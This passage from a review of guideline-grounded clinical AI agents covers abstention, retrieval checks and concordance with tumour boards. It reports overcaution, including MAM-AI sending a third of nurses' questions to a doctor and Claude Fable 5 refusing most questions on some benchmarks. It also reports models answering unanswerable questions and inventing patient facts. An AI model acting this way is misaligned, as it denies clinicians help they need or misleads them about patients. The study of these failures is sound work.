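A guideline that excludes the patient is probably the most dangerous of the five cases, because its text still appears to apply. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) warns that questions just outside a system's scope are hazardous because they resemble questions within it and can produce persuasive but unsafe answers. Software can catch some of these cases if a developer has stored each guideline's exclusions as conditions, as in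 VerClin.

In Ren's example of the missed guideline, the answer depended on a single term. Two questions described the same 20-year-old pregnant woman. The one with "severe nausea" retrieved a treatment section, and the answer named several drugs. The one with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical term for severe nausea and vomiting in pregnancy, retrieved the same source's definition section, a student exercise, and a passage that mentioned "an antiemetic" without naming one, and the answer was just as vague. If the agent had abstained at that point, the midwife would have wrongly concluded that the library had no advice.

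### Why the search does not show that something is missing

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a search by meaning always returns its closest passages, even if none of them answers the question. An agent that stops only when the search returns nothing will therefore almost never stop.

A developer could discard passages with low similarity scores, but Ren found no cutoff that worked. About a fifth of the 6,228 passages in the test gave complete and specific information on the question. A cutoff of 0.50 kept 90 percent of these good passages, but they made up only 26 percent of the passages kept. Raising the cutoff to 0.60 increased that share to 41 percent but lost three quarters of the good passages.

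Another approach is to check whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes an answer, which *S2G-RAG* (2026) does with a separate model call. Its prompt requires the model to judge only from the retrieved text, even if it knows the answer, and to list what is missing. If the question and the text use different names for the same thing, the list must include both names. That could help with the pregnant patient, because the software could then search again under both names.

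Chen and colleagues built a small checker called RINSE that combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them gives an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient together. Given two similar sets of passages, only one of which answered the question, RINSE scored that set higher 83.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for a much larger model. The questions were general, not medical, and RINSE was wrong in about one comparison in six, which is too often for a treatment agent to rely on this check alone.

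The same study shows why the answering model shouldn't be the only safeguard either. The researchers told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40 to 99 percent of the unanswerable questions, and some also refused many answerable ones. Phi-4 answered the fewest unanswerable questions, at 40 percent, but it also refused 18 percent of the answerable ones. All 12 models are small by current standards.

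Models decline to answer more readily when the passages are plainly irrelevant. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that had to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7 percent of the same general-knowledge questions correctly. A strict ban on using outside knowledge can therefore work, but when the search fails, the model also withholds answers it would have gotten right.

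Passages that narrow down the answer without settling it are harder to handle. *CLADE* (2026) studies how such passages lead models to guess instead of abstaining, for example when the text names only the answer's family. A hospital protocol that recommends "a macrolide" without naming a drug is an example. *CLADE* also cites research in which models told to abstain still answered when passages were misleading, but not when passages were missing.

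### Missed and needless abstentions

An agent can fail to abstain when it should, or abstain when it has a good answer. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to remove key details from medical exam questions, and gave models an option to abstain. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 49 cases and judged that abstaining was right in 38. The model abstained in only five of those 38, and in two of the other 11. The sample is small and multiple-choice questions encourage guessing, but failing to abstain in 33 of 38 cases is still a poor result. Larger models did not consistently do better, and Qwen models abstained slightly less with reasoning mode on.

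The wording of the option also matters. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice questions based on real clinical cases with an option to abstain. GPT-5.2 abstained in about 50 percent of cases when the option was "None of the above", in 25 percent when it was "I don't know", and in 20 percent when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong answer. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that other models also tend not to abstain, even with an option labelled "insufficient information".

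Models newer than GPT-5.2 may abstain more readily. Even so, it may help developers to word the option to abstain as a finding about the text, such as "no supplied recommendation applies", instead of an admission of ignorance. The study did not test that wording, but it is closer to the version that worked best.

Needless abstentions can be common too. MAM-AI runs on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, which fits on an Android device. With the original prompt, it responded to 32.7 percent of 312 primary care questions written by nurses with advice to see a doctor, instead of first-line treatment. Ren then rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician and to ask for concrete treatment before any advice to refer:

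| MAM-AI's answers | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the user to a doctor instead of answering | 32.7% | 3.2% |
| Key facts included | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| Potentially harmful | 12.8% | 15.7% |

The new prompt made the assistant far more useful, but potentially harmful answers rose slightly. In a separate test where the model was given the correct passages, answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55 out of 2,989. Language models did all the scoring, and Ren is not a clinician, so the harm figures are rough.

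A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to guidelines. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused between 8.0 and 99.4 percent of the questions on each of five of the eight benchmarks. On a set of rare diseases, it refused almost every case of inborn metabolic disease but answered far more of the cases of autoimmune disease in adults. Software should record such refusals separately, because otherwise the agent may report that no guideline applies when the model has not checked any.

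### Four policies

Once the agent has established that no supplied recommendation fits, a developer can choose between four policies:

| Policy | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain and refer | Patients whom every guideline excludes | Delay and extra work for specialists |
| Ask for missing facts | Cases where one fact decides whether a recommendation applies | Cannot help if no guideline exists |
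| Use weaker evidence, such as studies or similar past cases | Rare diseases and patients who have had many treatments | Clinicians may mistake it for guideline advice |
| Answer from the model's own knowledge, with a label | Emergencies in which no specialist is available | No source for the clinician to check |

Asking is best when the missing information is about the patient. If a hospital protocol excludes pregnant patients and the record doesn't mention pregnancy, one question can settle whether the protocol applies. The system prompt in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) instructs the model to name the missing information and state how it would change the recommendation, so the clinician can see whether the question is worth pursuing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse and then explain what is missing.

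Without such help, models often fail to ask. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that they treat facts missing from a patient's history as unimportant, and so mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of disease. Longer records can make this worse. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) posed 1,500 questions about facts that were missing from patients' records. Four models correctly answered that the information was insufficient 88 to 99 percent of the time when they had only the most recent visit, but only 70 to 91 percent of the time when they had the full record.

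In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested how models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more fact and deferring to a clinician. They gave the models 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the facts about each of 50 synthetic patients, without telling them how much was missing. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. With all the facts, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for GPT.

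The questions weren't clearly useful either. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6 percent of the time after receiving the fact it had chosen, compared with 57.1 percent after a randomly chosen fact. This difference could be due to chance, and the chosen facts did not reliably make the diagnoses more accurate. Adding the option to ask, alongside diagnosing and abstaining, prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones. For treatment, a developer can avoid much of this problem by storing the facts that each recommendation requires and having a program ask for any that are missing, as the Python function for penicillin allergy does.

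When guidelines no longer cover a patient, it is appropriate for the agent to use weaker evidence. *KnowGuard* (2025) searches a graph of medical knowledge for further evidence before it abstains. HemaGuide also looked for further evidence for a patient with plasma cell leukaemia that had progressed after several treatments. It identified a variant in the BRAF gene that probably drives cancer, found an early trial of drugs that block BRAF and a related protein, MEK, and based its recommendation on that trial. The tumour board had made the same decision.

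When no guideline applies, an answer based on other evidence can be valuable if the agent labels it clearly, such as "no guideline recommendation; based on one phase 2 trial". An answer based on past cases needs an even clearer label, because those cases show what a hospital's doctors decided, which may reflect a drug shortage or a patient's wishes, and don't show that the treatment worked.

An answer from the model's own knowledge is even weaker. Labeling it as unsourced warns the clinician but doesn't make the drug or dose any easier to check.

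### HemaGuide's fallback steps

HemaGuide combines several of these policies. Zoller and colleagues designed a series of fallbacks for patients whose disease the agent can't identify, because the diagnosis is pending or ambiguous, or isn't on its list of blood diseases:

1. The software assigns a general fallback category, so that it doesn't force the patient into the wrong disease's flowchart. Cases with molecular genetic results still go to molecular mode, and all others go to advanced mode.
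2. In advanced mode, it searches past tumour board cases across all diseases, comparing only the patients' clinical histories.
3. It translates the main diagnosis from German into English and searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and Crossref, an index it uses to find conference papers. The PubMed search covers trials and reviews from the past five years, and extends to 15 years if it finds too little.
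4. If no past case is similar enough and the literature search finds nothing relevant, the language model writes a recommendation without any source. The software flags the unclear diagnosis and the missing evidence, and records a reason such as "no sources" or "all sources irrelevant".

The last step breaks a strict ban on using the model's own treatment knowledge. The clinician gets a warning but still sees a specific treatment, which may be hard to disregard. That treatment may also be poor, since the model never matched the tumour board when tested without sources.

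Zoller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically evaluate how the agent behaves when its confidence is low. Their study therefore doesn't show how often HemaGuide reaches the last step or how good its recommendations are when it does. The similarity threshold is also uncalibrated, which adds to the uncertainty. Ren found no workable cutoff for an embedding model in the same EmbeddingGemma family as HemaGuide's default, but those figures don't carry over directly because HemaGuide compares patient histories with each other.

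A hospital that wants a strict ban could have the agent abstain instead of taking the last step, and list the searches it has already made. The hospital could also treat pending diagnoses differently from diseases the guidelines don't list. If a biopsy result is due tomorrow, the agent should usually wait for it instead of looking for patients with similar histories.

### CancerGUIDE: a confidence score as a trigger for referral

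An agent can also refer a case because its own recommendation looks unreliable. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) presents a confidence score that could trigger such a referral. Thirteen doctors, nearly all of them board-certified oncologists, traced 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer through the decision tree in the National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guideline, taking 46.5 minutes per patient on average. Eight model configurations, including three of GPT-5, then attempted the same task, and their final treatment matched the doctors' in 11 to 36 percent of cases. When two doctors annotated the same patient, they initially agreed exactly in seven of 11 cases.

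The score measures how consistent the answers are. Each model worked through a patient's case ten times. A simple statistical model then used some of the annotated cases to estimate how well agreement among those ten answers, and agreement with other models, predicted a correct treatment. On the remaining cases, the score had an average AUROC of 0.804, meaning that a correct recommendation scored higher than a wrong one about 80 percent of the time.

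The AUROC ranged from 0.703 to 0.981 across models. Llama-3.3-70B, the least accurate model, had the highest AUROC; its answers were wrong so often that its errors were easy to predict.

A hospital could refer every case that scores below a chosen cutoff. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong recommendations but also send more correct ones to specialists. But the score can't replace a check for guideline gaps, because a model that misses an exclusion may miss it ten times in a row and receive a high score. The test probably contained few real gaps, since the doctors had instructions to note when the guideline did not apply and move on to the next task. The models also had trouble recognising when a patient's care had departed from the guideline.

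### When abstaining is worth the delay

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent sees 100 patients. Guidelines cover 60 of them, and its recommendations for those patients are right 95 percent of the time. For the other 40, it could answer from memory and be right 60 percent of the time. If it answers every case, it gets 57 + 24 = 81 right and 3 + 16 = 19 wrong. If it instead refers the 40 to specialists, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. This prevents 16 errors, but 24 of the referred patients would have received the right recommendation from the agent.

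Which policy is better depends on the harm of a wrong recommendation, H, and the harm of a referral, D, which includes the delay. Answering every case causes a total harm of 19H, and abstaining on the uncovered cases causes 3H + 40D. Abstaining is therefore better when 40D < 16H, or D < 0.4H, where 0.4 is the agent's error rate on the uncovered cases. In general, an agent that is right with probability p should abstain when D < (1 − p)H.

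This calculation assumes that the agent recognises every gap. A more realistic agent might miss half of the gaps, as GPT-5.2 did at best in the test by Guo and colleagues, and needlessly refer a third of the covered cases, roughly as often as MAM-AI did with its original prompt. It would then answer 40 covered cases, with 38 right and 2 wrong, and 20 uncovered ones, with 12 right and 8 wrong. The table sets the harm of a wrong recommendation at 10 points and compares two values for the harm of a referral:

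| Policy | Right | Wrong | Referred | Total harm, referral = 1 | Total harm, referral = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 81 | 19 | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Abstain on every gap | 57 | 3 | 40 | 70 | 270 |
| Abstain, but misjudge many cases | 50 | 10 | 40 | 140 | 340 |

The low value might suit a patient with a slow-growing lymphoma whose tumour board meets in two days, and the high value someone with an unusual poisoning who is getting worse by the hour in a hospital with no specialist on duty. An agent that handles both kinds of patient needs a different rule for each. In the emergency, an answer from memory, labelled as such, could be better than none, provided the hospital has approved this in advance and the agent also tells the doctor whom to call.

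Specialists make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 10 percent of referred cases, each referral adds an expected harm of 0.1H, where H is the harm from a wrong treatment. If the agent is right 60 percent of the time from memory, abstaining is then better only when D, the harm from the delay, is less than 0.3H. But the agent may be right much less often than that. If it were always wrong, referral to a reliable specialist would be better unless the delay did as much harm as the wrong treatment.

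## How well guideline-grounded agents match expert decisions

HemaGuide, the blood cancer agent, makes much the same recommendation as a tumour board in about four out of five cases. Researchers call this share concordance. Concordance is hard to interpret without knowing where the reference decision came from, because specialists often disagree with one another and with the guidelines.

### Four reference standards

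| Reference standard | What agreement can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key drawn from a guideline | The agent applied the text as the key's author reads it | Whether the guideline suits the patient |
| Clinicians' ratings | Clinicians find the plan acceptable, even if they would have chosen another | Whether the raters are right |
| Tumour board decision | The agent reached the decision that specialists made for a real patient | Whether another board would have made it |
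| Patient outcomes | Patients do better or worse when their doctors use the agent | Which part of the agent made the difference |

Cancer studies most often compare models' recommendations with tumour board decisions. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 cases, and 29 of the studies used real board decisions. The models, most of which are now old, reached about 94 percent agreement for standard breast and prostate cancer treatment, but 20 to 60 percent for complex cases of sarcoma, a rare group of cancers.

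Some of this decline may come from the boards, since they also disagree with each other about difficult cases. In *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced*, 52 Danish specialists, grouped with their usual colleagues, discussed 15 difficult cases. The teams agreed completely on the stage, aim and treatment in only three. *The sarcoma ring trial* gave five common cases to 21 German-speaking centres and found low agreement between centres but very high agreement within each one. An agent that has learned one centre's habits could therefore score well at that centre and poorly at others.

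Disagreement between boards also limits the score an agent can reach. If two boards differ on 20 percent of cases, the agent can match at most one of them in each of those cases, so its average concordance with the two can't exceed 90 percent.

A board's decision may also differ from the treatment a patient receives. *Cross-sectional increase of adherence to multidisciplinary tumor board decisions* followed up 3,815 recommendations at a hospital in Bonn and found that doctors had carried out 80.1 percent of them. The most common reason for departing from a recommendation was the patient's wish.

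### What HemaGuide's parts contribute

Two treatment plans rarely match in every detail, so Zoller and colleagues score agreement out of 10. They give up to 4 points for the choice of drugs, 2 for the aim of treatment and 4 for adapting doses and risks to the patient. A recommendation counts as concordant if it scores at least 8. It can score only 6 if the drugs are entirely wrong, but it passes with half marks for the drugs and full marks for everything else.

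The researchers then ran 15 cases through 11 versions of the system, from the language model alone to the complete agent. Two haematologists scored all 165 answers without knowing which version had produced each one. The model alone matched the board in no cases but averaged 4.1 points, so it often got part of the plan right. The complete agent matched the board in 13 cases (86.7 percent) and averaged 9.0 points.

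With the flowcharts alone, the agent resolved every guideline case but only 20 percent of the advanced ones. A version with similar past cases, published research and a restated clinical question resolved 80 percent of the advanced cases, and a version with the tools for interpreting gene variants resolved every molecular case.

Each of these percentages comes from five cases, so a single case changes the result by 20 points. Even five out of five is compatible with a true rate of about 50 percent, and the difference between one and four advanced cases could be due to chance. The gap between the model alone and the complete agent is far too large to be due to chance. The perfect score on guideline cases may also be partly because the flowcharts come partly from the protocols of the hospital whose board supplied the answers.

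### Results at a second hospital and in a silent trial

Zoller and colleagues tested HemaGuide on cases from Munich University Hospital without adapting it to that hospital. They also ran a one-month silent trial in Heidelberg, where they had developed the agent. HemaGuide processed each patient's document the day before the board met, and the board decided without seeing the agent's recommendation.

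| Disease group | Munich | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphomas | 270 of 341 (79.2%) | 31 of 38 (81.6%) |
| Plasma cell diseases, such as myeloma | 70 of 77 (90.9%) | 14 of 17 (82.4%) |
| Leukaemias | 99 of 117 (84.6%) | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |
| Non-malignant blood diseases | 15 of 20 (75.0%) | None |
| All cases | 454 of 555 (81.8%) | 53 of 64 (82.8%) |

(The paper gives 70.0 percent for the non-malignant diseases, but 15 of 20 is 75 percent.)

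The Munich result is the better evidence because it covers 47 diseases and is large enough to put the true rate for similar cases between about 78 and 85 percent. The silent trial's range is wider, about 72 to 90 percent, but HemaGuide made its recommendations in that trial before anyone knew the board's decisions.

Both tests left out cases that could be hard for an agent in daily use. The researchers excluded 150 Munich cases, 87 of them because diagnostic information was missing. They also excluded 28 of the 92 consecutive cases in the silent trial. Both hospitals are large German university centres with access to much the same drugs, so the results may not apply to a small hospital or another country.

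### How HemaGuide and the boards disagreed

In the most common type of disagreement, HemaGuide recommended a different drug regimen from the board's, but one the researchers considered consistent with guidelines. These cases made up 57.3 percent of the disagreements in Munich and 36.4 percent (four of 11) in the silent trial. If all of these regimens were reasonable alternatives, HemaGuide's plan was acceptable in about 92 percent of the Munich cases and 89 percent of those in the silent trial.

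The remaining disagreements are harder to excuse. Across the studies, the researchers' categories for them included too much treatment, too little treatment, staging errors and missed contraindications. In the silent trial, seven of the 64 recommendations (11 percent) differed from the board's for a reason other than an alternative regimen.

HemaGuide hallucinated in 2 of 664 cases (0.3 percent), both from Munich. The researchers counted only fabricated drugs, clinical facts and treatment histories as hallucinations, so this rate excludes other errors, such as overlooking a real contraindication.

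The team tested the molecular tools separately on 70 gene variants, each a change to a single DNA letter. HemaGuide classified 56 of them the same way as the reference and never labelled a cancer-driving variant benign. The test did not include other kinds of genetic change, such as gene fusions.

### Comparisons with other models and with doctors

In another test, doctors rated recommendations for 45 complex cases on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them. The open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 3.21 on its own and 4.22 as part of HemaGuide. According to the methods section of the paper by Zoller and colleagues, the raters were four residents (doctors still in specialist training), one of them in the first year. Zoller and colleagues call them "expert hematologists", and the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) calls them "experienced" in its press release, *New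 AI System Provides Treatment Recommendations for Complex Blood Cancers*.

The comparison models are also a weak baseline by current standards. All six date from 2025, and the two from OpenAI's GPT-5 family were the small versions, mini and nano. The best proprietary models gained less from HemaGuide than open models did. A current flagship model would probably do better without the agent, which would reduce HemaGuide's advantage.

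HemaGuide also helped doctors in a simulated study of 30 complex cases. Four residents working alone matched the tumour board in about 60 percent of cases. With the agent, they came close to senior physicians and in some comparisons did better. The abstract describes this as beating seniors in their own specialty, but the caption to the results refers to cases outside it, which would be much less impressive.

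The study included only four residents and three seniors, too few for a firm conclusion. It also can't show whether the residents reasoned better with HemaGuide or simply copied its answers. Copying would raise their scores too, because HemaGuide usually agrees with the board. The seniors did not use HemaGuide, so its value to experienced specialists is unknown.

### When the guideline is the answer key

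In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) compared an agent with five junior clinicians at deciding whether and when to offer a PSA test, a blood test used to look for prostate cancer. The agent estimated each patient's life expectancy from his age and other illnesses, then searched a European and an American guideline. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with either guideline.

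| | Correct answers | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 95.5% | 9.7 seconds |
| Clinicians without references | 62.3% | 23 seconds |
| Clinicians with references | 74.1% | 28 seconds |

The clinicians took only five seconds longer when they could look things up, and the two guidelines have 239 and 47 pages. This comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do if they read the relevant section. The agent also had the documents on which the answer key was based, and the 44 patients were fictional. The agent's score of 95.5 percent comes from 42 cases that it got right in all five runs.

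Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, used the records of 30 real patients who had had surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. They gave GPT-5.4 the guideline documents and a structured summary of each case, ran it three times and took the majority answer. A surgical oncologist had worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient. Both the model and the hospital's tumour board fully followed the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases (70 percent), but these were not always the same cases:

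| | Board followed the guideline | Board departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model followed the guideline | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed from it | 4 | 5 |

The choice of reference can therefore change an agent's score considerably. An agent that scored 100 percent against this guideline-based answer key would disagree with the board in nine cases. The board may have had good reasons for those decisions that the written summary did not mention, such as a patient's frailty.

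The model followed the guideline in all ten patients with stage I disease but in only 11 of the 20 with later stages. It also did worse on bowel cancer (five of ten) than on the other two cancers (eight of ten each). The researchers point out that bowel cancer guidelines have more branches and often allow a choice between further treatment and monitoring. Of the 14 major deviations in individual runs, six involved further treatment where the guideline made it optional, so some of these may not have been errors.

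Consistency is a bigger concern. The researchers tested each case against German, European and American guidelines, and the model's three runs agreed completely in only 61 of the 90 combinations of case and guideline. A doctor who asked the same question twice could get different plans. The 70 percent figure is also imprecise because it comes from 30 patients at one hospital, and its plausible range is about 52 to 83 percent.

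### Patient data as found in practice

In most of these studies, someone had already selected the important facts about the patient. HemaGuide worked from documents that doctors had prepared for the tumour board, and GPT-5.4 from structured summaries. Hospital records are longer and messier. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this difference matters in 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's outlet valve. The models chose between open surgery and replacing the valve through a catheter, and the study compared their choices with the decisions of a heart team, which works much like a tumour board.

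The team chose the catheter procedure for 56 patients (70 percent), so a program that always recommended it would match the team's choice 70 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. For that program, p and e are both 0.70, so kappa is 0.

Many concordance figures don't account for how often experts choose the most common treatment. For example, *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports roughly 60 to 70 percent agreement with a tumour board for liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancers. That board recommended chemotherapy in 77 of 107 decisions (72 percent), so this level of agreement may reflect little more than a tendency to recommend chemotherapy.

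Roeschl and colleagues gave the models either the original discharge letters and test reports or a short patient summary written by physicians, with or without a summary of the European guideline. The best kappa was 0.22 with the original documents alone and 0.40 with the guideline summary added. With both the patient summary and the guideline summary, it reached 0.63, which is substantial agreement.

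The guideline did not prevent serious misreadings of the reports. Google's PaLM 2 recommended the catheter procedure for a 56-year-old man because of "severe frailty" and "previous cardiac surgery", neither of which he had.

The summaries made the task much easier because they followed the heart team's own form and so contained the facts on which the team had based its decision. Given those facts, an ordinary program that followed the guideline's flowchart agreed with the team about as well as the best models did. This supports using a language model to read the record and a program to apply the rule, although the models struggled with the reading.

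The tested models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and the reports were in German. Current models probably extract facts from long records more accurately. HemaGuide's results don't show whether this is true, because the documents it read were already summaries for a meeting.

### Trials in live care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports patient outcomes from a trial of a language model in live care in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an assistant called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant used GPT-4o to check what the officer entered in the patient's record, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Its prompt told the model to follow Kenyan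 national guidelines, but the assistant apparently gave officers no guideline passages to open, so it was not fully guideline-grounded.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, including return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but the uncertainty range for this estimate extended from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

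The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the assistant group and 9 percent of those in the other group.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher with the assistant. Several things may explain why outcomes didn't clearly improve. Most patients recovered anyway, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic. Officers also followed the advice fully in only 195 of 1,000 visits with a red alert, and partly in another 573.

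Trials can detect an effect on deaths when patients are sicker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which AI that was not a language model read heart tracings and warned doctors about high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. This result doesn't carry over to guideline agents, because warning that a patient is at high risk is very different from recommending a treatment, but it shows that such trials are feasible.

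There appears to be no comparable trial of an agent that draws its treatment recommendations from a supplied guideline and cites it. Only one of the 31 studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed included a survival analysis. The study by Buhr and colleagues took place at a working tumour board but had only 17 patients. According to DKFZ, the HemaGuide team is preparing a clinical trial of quality of care and long-term outcomes.

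### Whether following the guideline helps the patient

In *Position*, Shiva Kaul and Anjum Khurshid argue that medical AI relies too heavily on guidelines and expert opinion, in training and in testing. Because guidelines are meant for human readers, their decision trees have to stay simple and leave out many unusual circumstances. Guidelines also take years to write and are slow to change. Most importantly, they set a general professional standard and do not identify the best treatment for an individual.

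Asking clinicians to judge the answers does not remove the problem, because the rate of agreement doesn't establish who is right when they disagree. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with 5,105 answers from the HealthBench benchmark, which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each checked for factual errors. All three agreed on 66 percent of the answers. If GPT-4.1 was wrong about all the rest, its accuracy was 66 percent and the clinicians' was about 88 percent. If it was right about all of them, its accuracy was 100 percent and theirs was about 79 percent.

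*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* supports their concern with evidence from practice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits at Kenyan clinics that used a language model, and judged that its treatment guidance agreed with local guidelines in all but 14. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, including at least 101 where they had judged that the guidance agreed with the guidelines. High guideline agreement therefore did not rule out harm, though the two judgements may concern different parts of the same answer.

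Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on long-term patient records that include treatments and outcomes, and to test them against the results of randomised trials. They also point out that doctors follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 percent of the time. Some of these departures may be good decisions for individual patients. They acknowledge that others come from outdated training or lack of knowledge, and a guideline-grounded agent could correct those.

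The best argument for guidelines is that anyone can check a recommendation against them. Tung and colleagues could explain both of their agent's errors. In one case, the life expectancy rule had excluded a 72-year-old with strong risk factors for prostate cancer. In the other, the agent treated a PSA level of 2.8 as raised, although a passage it had retrieved gave the usual threshold as 3.0. A developer can correct the rule and add a test for the threshold. If a model wrongly recommended a drug based on patterns in thousands of patient records, a clinician would have no comparable way to find the mistake in a single case.

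A written standard also lets a doctor who disagrees with the agent record which recommendation they are setting aside and why. The guideline's authors can later look for patterns in those reasons. Hospitals can use the standard to review care too. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a randomised trial in two US emergency departments, in which a language model checked the care of sepsis patients against a national quality measure and doctors received feedback on the results.

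This reply justifies checking an agent's work against guidelines, but it doesn't show that patients benefit when the agent agrees with the guidelines. Whether they benefit depends on the evidence behind each recommendation and on how well the recommendation fits the patient. The case for following the agent is therefore stronger when a recommendation rests on large trials in similar patients than when it rests on the guideline panel's opinion.

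### Patients with several diseases

Guidelines written for single diseases are least reliable when a patient has several. Kaul and Khurshid give the example of an 87-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, heart failure and high blood pressure, whose heart had recently become weaker. She was taking five medicines and often missed doses. One of them, diltiazem, had caused swelling in her legs. She was taking furosemide for the swelling, and potassium tablets because furosemide lowered her potassium. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, in which one drug treats the side effects of another.

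OpenEvidence, an AI search service for clinicians, recommended increasing furosemide and adding two kinds of drug for a woman with a heart condition and swelling. It described the plan as guideline-directed. Her doctor instead reduced the furosemide, replaced her diltiazem and switched another medicine to a once-daily form. These changes successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling.

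One successful case can't show that the doctor's plan was better, since nobody knows how the patient would have done on the other plan. The guidelines are also only partly to blame. Heart failure guidelines generally advise against diltiazem when the heart pumps as weakly as hers did, so a careful reading would have supported stopping it. They are less helpful for recognising that a drug for one condition has caused a symptom that seems to come from another condition.

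The example also shows how two sound guidelines can conflict. Diltiazem is a common choice for slowing the heart rate in atrial fibrillation, but it can make this type of heart failure worse. An agent that looked only at an atrial fibrillation guideline might find good support for continuing the drug. Ranking guidelines by authority can't resolve the conflict, because both may be current national guidelines that apply to her.

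A program can easily detect some of these conflicts. Once the agent has retrieved a guideline for each diagnosis, the program can compare every proposed drug with the exclusions in all of them and with the medicines the patient already takes. AMIE retrieves several complete guidelines for each patient but relies on the model to reconcile them. Even when there is no direct conflict and each recommendation is reasonable on its own, the patient can end up with too much treatment. For example, if four guidelines each recommend two drugs, the patient ends up with eight. The agent should show the clinician the combined list and ask which treatments matter most to the patient.

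Concordance studies rarely test this well. In the study by Krollmann and colleagues, the case summaries recorded other diseases for only nine of the 30 patients. The researchers also classified any plan less intensive than the guideline's as undertreatment. By that rule, a doctor who stopped a drug to spare a frail patient its side effects would be counted as making an error.

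## Legal duties to show the basis, and rights in guideline text

In the United States, an agent can be exempt from classification as a medical device, depending partly on how well it shows the basis of its recommendations. The European Union has no such exemption. In both places, a developer may also need the publisher's permission to store or display the guideline.

### The US independent-review condition

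US law normally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software. The statute, section 360j(o) of title 21 on govinfo, the US government's publications site, sets four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from monitoring and similar systems.
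2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or clinical practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, dated January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It does not bind developers or the agency.

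An agent that reads ordinary notes and guidelines can easily meet the first two conditions, but one that reads genetic data may not. FDA counts a file of gene variants from a sequencing machine as a pattern, so software that recommends drugs from such a file is a device. Software that lists the approved drugs after a doctor types in the result of an FDA-authorised mutation test can stay exempt. In the US, HemaGuide's tools for interpreting gene variants would therefore probably be a device, while its guideline mode might not be. The law allows a product to combine device and non-device functions. FDA then regulates only the device function, but it can consider how the others affect that function.

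### One option or several

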